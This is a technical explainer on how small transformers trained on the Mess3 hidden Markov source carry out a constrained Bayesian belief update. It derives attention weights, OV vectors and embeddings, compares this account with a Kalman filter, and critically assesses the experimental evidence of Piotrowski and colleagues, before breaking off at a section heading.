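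The best choice for squared error is a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The vector $h_t$ represents the hidden state, with 2/3 in the entry for the true state and −1/3 in the other two. The vector $u_t$ represents the token in the same way. Any sum of separate contributions from the tokens is, up to a constant, a linear function of these token vectors, so the best linear estimate of $h_t$ is also the best additive one.

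Two averages describe the source. Given the state, the average token vector is $c\,h_t$. Given the previous state, the average new state vector is $\zeta h_{t-1}$. Before seeing the new token, the filter therefore expects the state $\zeta\hat h_{t-1}$ and the token $c\,\zeta\hat h_{t-1}$, where $\hat h$ is its estimate. It then corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected token:

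$$\hat h_t=\zeta\hat h_{t-1}+K\,(u_t-c\,\zeta\hat h_{t-1})=\zeta(1-cK)\,\hat h_{t-1}+K u_t .$$

The gain $K$ depends on how uncertain the filter is. Let $M$ be the average squared error before the new token and $P$ the error after it, both as fractions of the error of an observer who knows only the long-run distribution. Then

$$M=\zeta^2P+1-\zeta^2,\qquad K=\frac{cM}{c^2M+1-c^2},\qquad P=(1-cK)M .$$

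The term $1-\zeta^2$ is the uncertainty that each move of the source adds, and $1-c^2$ is the part of the token's variation that the state does not account for. Before the first token $M$ is 1, so $K$ equals $c$ and the filter agrees with the exact update. As more tokens arrive, $M$, $K$ and $P$ settle down. In the running example, substituting the third equation into the first and solving for the steady state gives

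$$0.16M^2+0.4743M-0.5859=0,$$

so $M=0.938$ and $K=0.379$. The influence of a token then shrinks at each step by

$$\zeta(1-cK)=0.55\times(1-0.4\times0.379)\approx0.47 .$$

The constrained update multiplies a token's influence by 0.55 at each step, so a token three steps back retains 17% of its original influence. In the filter it retains only 10%, because newer tokens have already supplied part of the same evidence. On an endless run of 0s, the filter reaches 0.807, much closer to the exact value of 0.818 than the constrained update's 0.926.

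The steady-state decay factor depends on $\alpha$ as well as on $x$. At $x=0.15$ it is 0.53 for $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.54 for $\alpha=0.4$, then falls to 0.47 at 0.6, 0.30 at 0.8 and zero at 1, where only the current token matters. It is also lower at $\alpha=0$, below the range of good fit, where it is 0.42. If training pushes attention even partly towards the best additive estimate, the intermediate figure will change shape with $\alpha$ in a way that the constrained formula cannot reproduce.

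In the running example, however, Piotrowski and colleagues observed attention weights that fade by a factor of roughly 0.55 per step, as the constrained update implies. The filter has only a very small advantage there. Over long sequences, it removes 20.4% of the squared error left by predicting from the long-run distribution alone. The constrained update removes 19.8%, or 20.1% after the uniform shrinking by 12%, which a network could do with a linear map. Training that mainly rewarded a good additive estimate would therefore favor the filter's factor of 0.47 over 0.55 only slightly.

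### Why an MLP changes what attention should compute

An MLP is another reason a network may not learn the filter. The filter is the best choice if attention's sum is itself the final estimate, or if only a linear map follows it. But an MLP can transform the sum nonlinearly before the network makes its prediction, so attention only needs to supply a sum from which the MLP can recover the belief, even if that sum isn't close to the belief itself.

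In the running example, a simple nonlinear function brings the constrained sum close to exact beliefs on short sequences. It makes the belief in state $i$ proportional to $3^{N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the discounted count for that state and 3 is the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, the factor by which a token favours its own state over each of the others. The resulting beliefs depend only on the differences between the counts, which equal the differences between the constrained beliefs divided by $c$. This is therefore a fixed function of the constrained point and needs no other information about the context.

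| Tokens so far | Exact belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Best additive estimate | Belief proportional to $3^{N_i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.764, 0.118, 0.118 | 0.793, 0.104, 0.104 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.330, 0.527, 0.143 | 0.314, 0.515, 0.172 |
| endless run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.807, 0.096, 0.096 | 0.852, 0.074, 0.074 |
| endless run of 1s, then 0 | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 | 0.476, 0.428, 0.096 | 0.383, 0.489, 0.128 |

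The curved function is closer than the filter on the two short sequences but does worse on the endless run of 0s. Neither method is very accurate on the last row. An MLP can learn other functions, including ones that also use the current token, whose embedding is still in the residual stream.

The curved function works because evidence adds in logarithms. In the exact update, a 0 triples the ratio between the belief in state 0 and the belief in either other state, which adds $\ln 3$ to the logarithm of that ratio. The next move of the source pulls the ratio back towards one. Near the centre of the triangle, this multiplies the logarithm by $\zeta$, or 0.55. Far from the centre, the logarithm shrinks more. On an endless run of 0s, each move takes the ratio from 9 to 3, which halves its logarithm. On runs of a single token, the logarithm keeps 50% to 56% of its value at each move. If a sum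 will pass through a suitable curve, its token weights should decay at about that rate, which is slower than the filter's 0.47.

This makes 0.55 a reasonable choice for attention in the running example, but it does not prove that training must find it. An MLP could also correct the output of a somewhat faster-fading sum, and the loss depends on attention and the MLP together. The argument for 0.55 weakens when tokens are much stronger evidence. At $\alpha=1$ and $x=0.15$, 1 still has the larger discounted count after a long run of 1s followed by a 0, so any function that simply favours the largest count would give the wrong state. The MLP would have to rely on the current token, or attention would have to fade the past more quickly.

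## Deriving the attention pattern, value-output vectors and embeddings

The constrained belief update adds up one correction per token, and an attention head adds up one weighted OV vector per position. Setting the two sums equal gives equations for the attention weights, the OV vectors and the embeddings. The constrained update expresses the distance between two positions as a matrix power, $T^{d-s}$, but an attention weight is a single number, so the first step is to use eigenvalues to convert one into the other.

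### Splitting the powers of the transition matrix

The vector $\vec\delta_z$ is the correction from token $z$ at the moment it appears. For a 0 in the running example, it is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). Because $\pi T=\pi$, the correction from a token $z$ that appeared $n$ steps back is $\vec\delta_z T^n$.

A row vector $\vec u$ is a left eigenvector of $T$ if multiplying it by $T$ only rescales it, so that $\vec u\,T=\lambda\vec u$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Multiplying $n$ times then gives $\lambda^n\vec u$. The transition matrix of the running example is

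$$T=\begin{bmatrix}0.70&0.15&0.15\\0.15&0.70&0.15\\0.15&0.15&0.70\end{bmatrix}.$$

The long-run distribution $\pi$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Every vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with the decay eigenvalue, 0.55. These vectors form a plane, so the eigenvalue 0.55 has multiplicity two. This is the plane of the belief triangle, shifted so that the triangle's centre is at the origin.

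Most vectors are not eigenvectors, but for many matrices one can split any vector into parts that are. The tool for this is a projection operator $T_\lambda$, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector belonging to the eigenvalue $\lambda$ and removes the rest. Riechers and Crutchfield (2016), in *Beyond the Spectral Theorem*, set out its properties. Applying the same projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, applying two different ones in succession gives zero, and all of them together sum to the identity matrix $I$. If $T$ is diagonalizable, meaning that it has enough eigenvectors to build every vector, it follows that

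$$T^n=\sum_\lambda \lambda^n\,T_\lambda .$$

This is the spectral decomposition. Mess3 has two projections, $T_1=\mathbf 1\pi$, in which every entry is 1/3, and

$$T_\zeta=I-\mathbf 1\pi=\frac13\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

We can check the formula by computing the chance of being back in the starting state after two moves. The formula gives $1/3+0.55^2\times 2/3=0.535$, and adding the probabilities of the possible paths gives $0.7^2+2\times0.15^2$, which is also 0.535.

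Some transition matrices have too few eigenvectors to be diagonalized. Riechers and Crutchfield extend the decomposition to these matrices, which adds terms such as $n\lambda^{n-1}$. At $\lambda=0.55$, this term is 1, 1.10, 0.91 and 0.67 over the first four steps, so it rises before it falls. The decomposition for Mess3 has no such terms because its transition matrix is symmetric and therefore diagonalizable.

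The entries of $\vec\delta_z$ sum to zero, so the projection for eigenvalue 1 removes it completely. For any diagonalizable source whose eigenvalue 1 occurs only once, the correction from $n$ steps back is therefore

$$\vec\delta_z\,T^n=\sum_{\lambda\ne1}\lambda^n\,\vec\delta_z T_\lambda ,$$

and for Mess3 it is just $\zeta^n\vec\delta_z$. All the dependence on distance is now in a number, which an attention weight can match.

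With more than one such eigenvalue, a single head generally could not match the correction at every distance, because an attention weight can shorten an OV vector but cannot change its direction. For example, if a source had eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.3 besides 1, the two parts of a correction would shrink to 0.8 and 0.3 of their original sizes after one step, and to 0.33 and 0.002 after five. The correction would then point almost entirely in the direction of the part that decays more slowly. In Mess3 the direction does not change, so one head is enough provided that $\zeta$ is not negative.

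### The linear-map assumption

The residual stream has 64 dimensions and the belief triangle has two. To compare them, Piotrowski and colleagues assume that some linear map $f$ takes the stream after attention to the constrained belief, measured from the centre of the triangle:

$$f(\vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{mid}})=\vec r_d-\pi=\sum_{s=1}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,\vec\delta_{z_s}.$$

Linearity allows $f$ to pass through the attention sum and act on each vector separately:

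$$f(\vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{mid}})=f(\vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{pre}})+\sum_{s\le d}A_{d,s}\,f(\vec v_s).$$

If the map were curved, it would mix contributions from different positions, and the derivation would stop here.

The regressions of Shai and colleagues make a linear map plausible, and in *Beliefs in feedback* a linear fit after the last layer explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the beliefs about each source by step 50,000 of training. Both results are for exact beliefs after an MLP has acted, while the assumption is about the residual stream before the MLP and the points of the constrained update.

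The map $f$ keeps two directions of the stream, which span the belief plane, and discards the other 62. An embedding can therefore lie entirely in the discarded directions, so that $f(\vec x^{\,\mathrm{pre}})=0$, and still identify its token. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can then map this embedding to an OV vector in the belief plane.

### Matching the terms

Piotrowski and colleagues next equate the terms that belong to the same source position. For every earlier position, $s<d$, this gives

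$$A_{d,s}\,f(\vec v_s)=\zeta^{\,d-s}\,\vec\delta_{z_s},$$

and for the current position, which also contributes its own embedding,

$$f(\vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{pre}})+A_{d,d}\,f(\vec v_d)=\vec\delta_{z_d}.$$

Two equal sums need not have equal terms, so this step needs a justification. If the attention weights depend only on positions, which is nearly true of the trained networks, each term involves a single token. Replacing the token at one position then changes only that position's term, which must change by the same amount in both sums. Matching terms can therefore differ only by constants that do not depend on the tokens, and these constants must sum to zero at each destination.

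Such constants can exist in a real network. For example, every OV vector could contain the same extra vector. Because the attention weights at each destination sum to one, the head would add exactly one copy of this vector at every destination, and the embeddings could subtract it. The equations above set all these constants to zero. In practice, this means subtracting the average over the three tokens from the vectors at each position, which works because $\vec\delta_0$, $\vec\delta_1$ and $\vec\delta_2$ sum to zero.

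Conversely, if the terms match one by one and no OV vector vanishes in the belief plane, attention cannot depend on the tokens. The OV vector at position $s$ depends only on the token there, so $A_{d,s}$ can vary only with that token. But if changing a token changed only the weight at its position, the weights would no longer sum to one. Assuming that the terms match one by one is therefore almost equivalent to assuming that attention depends only on position.

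### Three predictions

The first result concerns the attention pattern. The OV vector of a source is the same whichever later position reads it. Moving the destination one step further away multiplies the right-hand side of the equation for earlier positions by $\zeta$, so the attention weight must shrink by that factor too:

$$A_{d+m,s}=\zeta^m A_{d,s}\qquad\text{for } d>s .$$

In the running example, if position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.4, position 3 must give it 0.22 and position 4 must give it 0.121. The rule starts from the position just after the source, so it does not relate the weight a position gives itself to the weight the next position gives it.

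Setting $d=s+1$ in the same equation gives the OV vectors:

$$f(\vec v_s)=\frac{\zeta}{A_{s+1,s}}\,\vec\delta_{z_s}.$$

All OV vectors for the same token must be parallel, wherever the token appears, and their lengths are inversely proportional to the attention they receive from the next position. This is because the attention weight times the OV vector must equal $\zeta\vec\delta_z$ at the next position.

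Substituting this into the equation for the current position gives the embeddings:

$$f(\vec x_s^{\,\mathrm{pre}})=\left(1-\frac{\zeta A_{s,s}}{A_{s+1,s}}\right)\vec\delta_{z_s}.$$

In the belief plane, each embedding must lie along the same line as its token's OV vector. The number in brackets can be positive, zero or negative. The embedding adds whatever information about the current token the head does not supply, and it points opposite to the OV vector if the head supplies too much.

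For Mess3, the error in the preprint's formula shortens every $\vec\delta_z$ by the same factor, so the attention pattern and the ratios between the vectors don't change.

### What the equations leave free

The rule for attention fixes each column of the pattern below the diagonal once one of its entries is known. The requirement that every row sum to one supplies another condition. At position $d-1$, all earlier sources together receive whatever that position does not give itself, $1-A_{d-1,d-1}$. One step later they receive $\zeta$ times as much. What remains at position $d$, after its attention to itself, goes to position $d-1$:

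$$A_{d,d-1}=1-A_{d,d}-\zeta\,(1-A_{d-1,d-1}).$$

Position 1's attention weight on itself must be 1. Every other position's weight on itself is free, provided that the formula above never gives a negative weight. This leaves nine free weights out of 55 when there are ten positions. Choosing them determines the rest of the pattern and the lengths of the OV vectors and embeddings. Position 10 is a partial exception. No later position attends to it, so the equations fix only the sum of its embedding and its weighted OV vector.

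The simplest choices give every position from the second onwards the same self-attention. The next table shows three such choices for $\zeta=0.55$, with vectors as multiples of $\vec\delta_z$.

| Self-attention from position 2 on | Attention of position 2 to position 1 | Attention of each later position to the one before | OV vector at position 1 | OV vectors after that | Embedding at position 1 | Embeddings after that |
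|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.315 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.550 | 0.248 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 1.38 | 3.06 | −0.38 | −0.83 |

All three rows produce exactly the same constrained beliefs. A network that attends heavily to the current token and one that attends to it lightly can therefore perform the same computation, with embeddings of opposite sign. Piotrowski and colleagues take the attention weights from the trained network and test the relations between the weights and the vectors. The theory does not predict the self-attention in advance.

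The first OV vector is the shortest in all three cases, at 0.45 times the length of the others. Position 2 has only one earlier source, so that source receives all the attention that position 2 does not place on itself. Later positions divide the same amount among several sources. The first source receives unusually strong attention from position 2, so its vector has to be shorter.

Uneven self-attention could reverse this. If the self-attention weight were 0.9 at position 2 and 0.45 at position 3, the first OV vector would be 5.5 times $\vec\delta_z$ and the second only 1.1 times. So the equations give a short first vector when self-attention is fairly steady across positions.

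### A full solution for the running example

The embeddings in the middle row of the table have no component in the belief plane, so only the head contributes to that plane. The embedding formula gives zero exactly when $A_{s+1,s}=\zeta A_{s,s}$, meaning that the constant fading also applies to a position's attention to itself. Putting this into the formula for the row sums gives $A_{d,d}=1-\zeta=0.45$ for every position after the first. This is the only solution in which no embedding has a component in the plane (leaving aside the last position). The first four rows of its attention matrix are as follows.

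| Destination | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 | Weight on position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1664 | 0.1361 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |

Each row sums to one. In each column, every entry below the diagonal is 0.55 times the one above it. The OV vector for a 0 at position 1 is $0.55/0.55=1$ times $\vec\delta_0$, or (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). For a 0 at any later position it is $0.55/0.2475=2.22$ times $\vec\delta_0$, or (0.593, −0.296, −0.296).

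To check the solution on the sequence 0, 1, take the head's output at position 2:

$$0.55\,(0.267,-0.133,-0.133)+0.45\,(-0.296,\,0.593,\,-0.296)=(0.013,\,0.193,\,-0.207).$$

Adding 1/3 to each entry gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), the constrained belief after 0, 1. At position 3, multiplying each token's weight by its vector length gives 0.3025, 0.55 and 1, as the constrained update requires.

Adding the longer OV vector for a 0 to the centre of the triangle gives (0.926, 0.037, 0.037), the constrained belief after an endless run of 0s. As a run of any one token gets longer, the head's output approaches that token's vector, and the three vectors mark the corners of the region that the intermediate fractal can occupy.

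In this solution, a parallel layer can reproduce a step-by-step process called exponential smoothing. From position 2 onwards, each row of the table is 0.55 times the row above it, plus 0.45 on the new position. The output at each position is therefore 0.55 times the previous output plus 0.45 times the newest OV vector, although the head never uses the previous output. The head can do this in parallel because the factor 0.55 is the same for every token, unlike its counterpart in the exact update, so it can multiply several steps together in advance.

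### How softmax can produce the pattern

Scores that depend only on the source's position are enough to produce these weights, so every destination can have the same query. In any row after the second, the weight on each position from the third onwards must be $1/0.55$ times the weight on the position before it, so the scores must rise by $\ln(1/0.55)\approx0.60$ per position. Position 1 needs an extra $\ln(1/0.45)\approx0.80$ added to the score that this linear rise would give it.

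| Source position | Score | Exponential of the score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.818 | 1.818 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.488 | 3.306 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 2.705 | 6.011 |

The attention weight on a source position is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials up to and including the destination. For position 3, the weights are $1/3.306=0.3025$ on position 1, $0.818/3.306=0.2475$ on position 2 and $1.488/3.306=0.45$ on itself.

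In this solution, the head's scores rise with absolute position, and the head does not compute the distance between tokens. The causal mask lets one more position into the softmax at each step. Because that position has the highest score so far, the softmax total grows by a factor of $1/0.55$, and normalisation shrinks every earlier weight to 0.55 of its previous value. The place vectors only need to supply the rising score and a component shared by all positions, from which $W_Q$ can make the constant query. Over ten positions, the scores span about 4.8.

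Without the bonus, the weight on position 1 would fade too fast near the start, as in the earlier three-position example. It would shrink to 0.46 of its value between destinations 2 and 3, but the rule requires 0.55. Changing the length of the first OV vector could not fix this, because all later destinations receive the same vector.

A constant query also determines most of the self-attention weights that the equations left free. When the destination moves from $d$ to $d+1$, the softmax total grows, so all the weights from the old row shrink by the same factor. From destination 2 onwards, the attention rule sets this factor to 0.55. The weight from position $d$ to itself therefore also shrinks by 0.55, which is exactly the condition for an embedding to have no component in the belief plane. The embedding at position 1 is the only exception, and a steady rise in the scores from position 2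 onwards removes its component too.

This may help explain why Piotrowski and colleagues find the token embeddings clustered close to the origin. A head with self-attention of 0.30 or 0.60 would need a query that distinguishes the current position from the others. At 0.30, for instance, the key at each position after the first would have to score 0.65 lower with the query from its own position than with queries from later positions. Gradient descent may learn a constant query more easily, but this is a conjecture.

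### A conflict with additive embeddings

The derivation lets the OV vector at each position take any length, but the embeddings do not quite allow this. An embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and $W_V$, $W_O$ and $f$ are all linear, so replacing a 0 with a 1 must change $f(\vec v_s)$ by the same amount at every position. In the worked solution, however, the change is 2.22 times as large at position 2 as at position 1.

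No other choice of self-attention avoids the conflict. Suppose that the part of the OV vector that depends on the token is $c\,\vec\delta_z$ at every position and the corresponding part of the embedding is $e\,\vec\delta_z$. The equation for the current position then requires

$$e+A_{d,d}\,c=1\qquad\text{for every } d .$$

$A_{d,d}$ is 1 at position 1 and smaller at later positions, because earlier tokens must receive some attention. Both conditions can hold only if $c$ is zero, and then the head moves no information about the tokens. A single head that follows the formulas literally, with additive embeddings and attention by position, therefore cannot implement the constrained update exactly.

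Layer normalisation, which the formulas omit, can solve this problem. It divides each embedding by the spread of its entries before the head reads it. If the place vector at position 1 is unusually large, the division shrinks the token's part of the embedding there, so the OV vector differs less from token to token. The worked solution requires the spread at position 1 to be about 2.2 times that at other positions. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found no such unevenness in models trained on a different task, where layer normalisation rescaled all tokens almost equally.

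This division does not apply to the embedding that stays in the residual stream, so that embedding's token-dependent part must still be the same at every position. The worked solution satisfies this because that part is zero everywhere in the belief plane. But with measured attention weights in the embedding formula, the values may differ between positions. This may be related to a mismatch in the first two embeddings that Piotrowski and colleagues report but cannot explain.

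### Which steps are proved

The equations follow by algebra from the linear map and the constrained sum. Any attention pattern and vectors that satisfy them produce the constrained belief exactly. Conversely, a head that attends by position and produces the constrained belief must satisfy them, apart from the token-independent constants. Piotrowski and colleagues add that the details of the correspondence no longer hold when the first layer has many heads.

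The derivation assumes that attention computes the constrained update, but two of the three predictions would also hold if attention computed some other sum in which each token's correction fades by a constant factor $g$. The same steps would give the same equations with $g$ in place of $\zeta$, apart from an overall scale. Same-token OV vectors would still be parallel, with lengths inversely proportional to the next position's attention, and the embeddings would lie along the same lines. The best additive predictor, once it has settled down, is a sum of this kind with $g\approx0.47$. Parallel vectors are therefore evidence that attention computes a sum with a constant decay factor. Evidence for the constrained belief update in particular has to come from the value of that factor, which should equal $1-3x$ for every $\alpha$.

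Attention that depends only on position, followed by a weighted sum of token embeddings, does not guarantee the belief that an additive Bayesian observer would hold. In the experiments on latent common causes, models infer a hidden cause from variables that it influences. Each model has one working attention layer that combines the observed tokens in this way, much as the derivation assumes. But in an analysis of two-token inputs pooled over 45 models, the belief coordinate after attention took only three values, for evidence in favour, evidence against and conflicting evidence, while the correct belief took five.

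The derivation also does not prove that training must arrive at any of these solutions. It contains no argument about gradient descent, and Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why training converges on such circuits. If a head performs the constrained update, its weights must satisfy their equations, so measuring the weights could refute the hypothesis.

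## Testing the predictions on trained models

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 and compared the learned attention weights, OV vectors and embeddings with those the equations give.

### Training and recording

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$. Each network had a 64-dimensional residual stream, an MLP with 256 hidden units, learned position vectors and one or two attention heads, depending on the parameters of the source. It used no start-of-sequence token. They trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, using a learning rate of 0.0001, no weight decay, batches of 128 and about 15 million tokens in total.

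If the training sequences were ten tokens long, this comes to about 1.5 million sequences, or 11,700 training steps. Only 59,049 different ten-token sequences exist, so each appeared about 25 times on average. The experiment therefore tests how a network computes its predictions on familiar inputs and provides little evidence about new ones. The training was also short. Shai and colleagues trained their network on about 640 million tokens, more than forty times as many.

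After training, Piotrowski and colleagues ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through each network and recorded the residual stream. The February 2025 preprint omits some details needed to repeat the experiment, including the width of the attention head, the length of the training sequences and whether the networks used layer normalisation. Layer normalisation matters most, because without it a single head with additive embeddings cannot implement the constrained update exactly.

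| Stage | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One vector for each token at each position | A multiple of the token's correction $\vec\delta_z$, calculated from the measured attention |
| OV vectors | The embeddings after $W_V$ and $W_O$ | Parallel vectors for each token, with lengths calculated from the measured attention |
| Attention | The weights $A_{d,s}$ | Columns that shrink by $\zeta$ per step |
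| Residual stream before the MLP | One vector for each sequence | Constrained beliefs |
| Residual stream after the MLP | One vector for each sequence | Exact beliefs |

### Finding the plane

Piotrowski and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to compare 64-dimensional activation vectors with points in a triangle. PCA subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two coordinates preserves as much of the variance as any two-dimensional projection can.

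PCA doesn't use the correct beliefs, so it can't fit the activations to them, as a regression with 64 inputs might. In some cases, Piotrowski and colleagues rotated the axes slightly to align them with directions from the theory. A rotation within the plane of the plot preserves the picture's shape, but one that mixed in a third component would change it.

The following table gives the share of the variance that the leading components hold together, for two of the networks with $x=0.15$.

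| Components | After attention, $\alpha=0.6$ | After attention, $\alpha=0.2$ | After the MLP, $\alpha=0.6$ | After the MLP, $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% | 54.1% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

In the running example, the first two components after attention account for 46.5% and 42.5% of the variance. The theory would suggest two nearly equal shares, because the constrained beliefs spread equally in both directions of their plane. But a third component accounts for another 9.7%, which the theory does not address.

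The third component may reflect position in the sequence. If a network treats the three tokens alike and its attention does not depend on them, token-dependent variation should appear in pairs of components with equal variance. A component without a partner would then have to come from the positional embeddings. One could check this by subtracting the average activation for each sequence length before running PCA, which should remove the third component. At $x=0.5$, five components are needed to explain 98% of the variance, and Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that this may be because the source's beliefs oscillate.

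PCA finds the directions of largest variation, whether or not they are relevant, and the last column of the table shows this weakness. After the MLP, one component holds 96.2% of the variance at $\alpha=0.2$, although the exact beliefs also spread equally in two directions. Most of that variance probably has little to do with beliefs.

### What matched

Piotrowski and colleagues compare the calculated and learned weights in detail for the running example. The attention weights fall by a factor of roughly 0.55 per step, whatever the tokens are. In their plot of these weights, the values calculated from the attention rule are close to the learned ones.

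The OV vectors form three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. Attention from position 2 to position 1 is much stronger than attention from any later position to the one before it, and the OV vectors at position 1 are shorter than the others, as the equations require. The embeddings also form three clusters, close to the origin, and are parallel to the OV vectors.

To show how these parts work together, Piotrowski and colleagues drew the head's calculation for the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 0. At each of the five positions, they plotted the weighted OV vectors that make up the sum, along with the sums for all other sequences of that length. As the number of possible sequences grows from three at position 1 to 243 at position 5, the points fill in the intermediate fractal.

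Piotrowski and colleagues claim in their lay summary that mathematical theory can predict "exactly" what the internal structures should look like. Simplex was more careful in its progress report, writing that the theory works well for the activations after attention, "though not perfectly".

### The first two embeddings

The predictions fail most clearly for the embeddings at positions 1 and 2. These are parallel to the OV vectors, as predicted, but point opposite to the predicted direction. Piotrowski and colleagues write that they do not understand why. Their main figure shows predicted embeddings only from position 3 onwards, and an appendix plots the first two.

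The equations themselves offer a likely explanation. Dividing the formula for the embedding by the formula for the OV vector, and using the fact that each row of attention weights sums to one, gives

$$f(\vec x_s^{\,\mathrm{pre}})=\frac{1-\zeta-A_{s+1,s+1}}{\zeta}\,f(\vec v_s).$$

The predicted embedding at a position thus depends on the next position's self-attention. In the running example, the embedding points in the same direction as the OV vector if that self-attention is below 0.45 and in the opposite direction if it is above, so a small change near this value can reverse the predicted direction.

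Suppose, for example, that self-attention is 0.40 at positions 2 and 3 and 0.50 from position 4 onwards. The equations then give these values, with vectors as multiples of $\vec\delta_z$:

| Position | Self-attention | Attention from the next position | OV vector | Predicted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.270 | 2.04 | +0.19 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.170 | 3.24 | −0.29 |
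| 4 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 2.44 | −0.22 |

A real network could not have these embeddings, because the token-dependent part of an additive embedding cannot change sign between positions 2 and 3. If the learned embeddings match the later predictions, they must differ from the first two.

This is the pattern that Piotrowski and colleagues found. If the explanation is right and the attention rule holds well, the measured self-attention should lie on one side of 0.45 at positions 2 and 3 and on the other side at later positions. The attention pattern they recorded would be enough to check this. The explanation would still leave open why training settles on such a pattern.

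The mismatch is small compared with the OV vectors. In the example, every predicted embedding is 9% as long as the OV vector at the same position. But the sign error shows that the network does not exactly carry out the constrained update at the first few positions.

### How much the agreement proves

Most of the comparisons are by eye. The preprint quantifies the variance shares and how closely the networks' outputs match the optimal probabilities, but gives no error figure for the predicted attention weights, OV vectors or fractals. It also reports no error bars or repeated training runs with different random seeds. The abstract of the ICML version by Piotrowski and colleagues describes an extension to networks with several layers, but no additional test of this kind.

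Some of the agreement would occur even if the theory were wrong. Without layer normalisation, additive embeddings automatically make OV vectors for the same token parallel after one subtracts the average over the three tokens. Layer normalisation mainly changes their lengths. Because the tokens play interchangeable roles in Mess3, one would expect almost any network that has learned this source to produce three evenly spaced clusters.

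The short OV vectors at position 1 are more informative because they suggest that the network uses layer normalisation or some other scaling that depends on position. A place vector shifts the OV vectors of all three tokens equally, so it cannot shorten them as measured from their average. Their lengths are a real prediction, although the calculation uses the measured attention weights.

By the formula above, the embeddings near the origin follow from self-attention being close to 0.45, so they are not independent evidence.

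The attention pattern provides the strongest test. With ten positions, it has 55 weights. Given the nine weights that each position places on the one just before it, the rule predicts the 36 weights on more distant positions using a single constant, $\zeta=0.55$, which comes from the source and is not fitted to the network. The remaining ten are self-attention weights, which are determined because each row sums to one. The running example is not a fresh test, because its observed decay helped to suggest the theory. Networks trained at new values of $x$ could provide one. At $x=0.05$, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, the weights should shrink by factors of 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.25.

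### Telling two decay factors apart

The fractals alone can hardly distinguish the constrained update's decay factor of 0.55 from the best linear filter's 0.47. If a head adds up token vectors with decay factor $a$, and another does so with decay factor $b$, then the share of variance that a linear fit between their outputs explains is

$$R^2=\frac{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}{(1-ab)^2},$$

for long sequences in which all tokens are independent and equally likely. This is a good approximation for a dataset that contains every sequence once. With factors of 0.55 and 0.47, the fit explains 98.7% of the variance. Even a factor of 0.40, the correct value for a different source with $x=0.20$, gives 96.3%. A close match between the activations and the constrained fractal is therefore weak evidence unless the match is clearly worse for the wrong parameters.

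Balcells and colleagues, who studied much larger models, fitted a linear map to beliefs under one set of HMM parameters. The map also decoded beliefs well under similar parameters, but poorly under dissimilar ones. The same comparison would be a useful control here.

A better way to measure the decay factor is to divide the attention each source position receives from one destination by the attention it receives from the previous destination. The source's OV vector is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on the vector's length. Repeating this at a fixed $x$ and several values of $\alpha$ should separate the two theories, since the decay factor depends on $\alpha$ in the filter theory but not in the constrained one.

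| $\alpha$ | Constrained update, $x=0.15$ | Linear filter, $x=0.15$ | Constrained update, $x=0.05$ | Linear filter, $x=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The decay factor is easier to measure when $x$ is small, because distant tokens keep more of their weight. Over five steps at $\alpha=0.6$, a weight shrinks to 5.0% under the constrained update and 2.2% under the filter if $x=0.15$, but only to 44% and 23% if $x=0.05$. Measurements at $\alpha=0.8$ could also help explain why the constrained fractal fits poorly there. A drop in the decay factor towards the filter's value would mean that the network discounts old evidence more heavily than the constrained update does.

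After training, each attention weight is a fixed function of the input, and an experimenter can run every input, so sampling error is not a concern. The uncertainty comes from training itself, and training several networks with different seeds would show whether 0.55 and 0.47 lie within the normal variation between runs.

The length of training also needs checking. Farrugia-Roberts used a simple model of his longest run to illustrate his idea that a network may settle near the ideal beliefs but not on them. In that model, the regression error falls while the activations approach both the ideal arrangement and the one they settle on, may rise as they pass the ideal one, and levels off at the squared distance between the two. The model reproduced the shape of his curve but not its exact values. Tracking a network's distance from both the constrained update and the filter during training would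 similarly show whether it was settling on either.

### Testing causes

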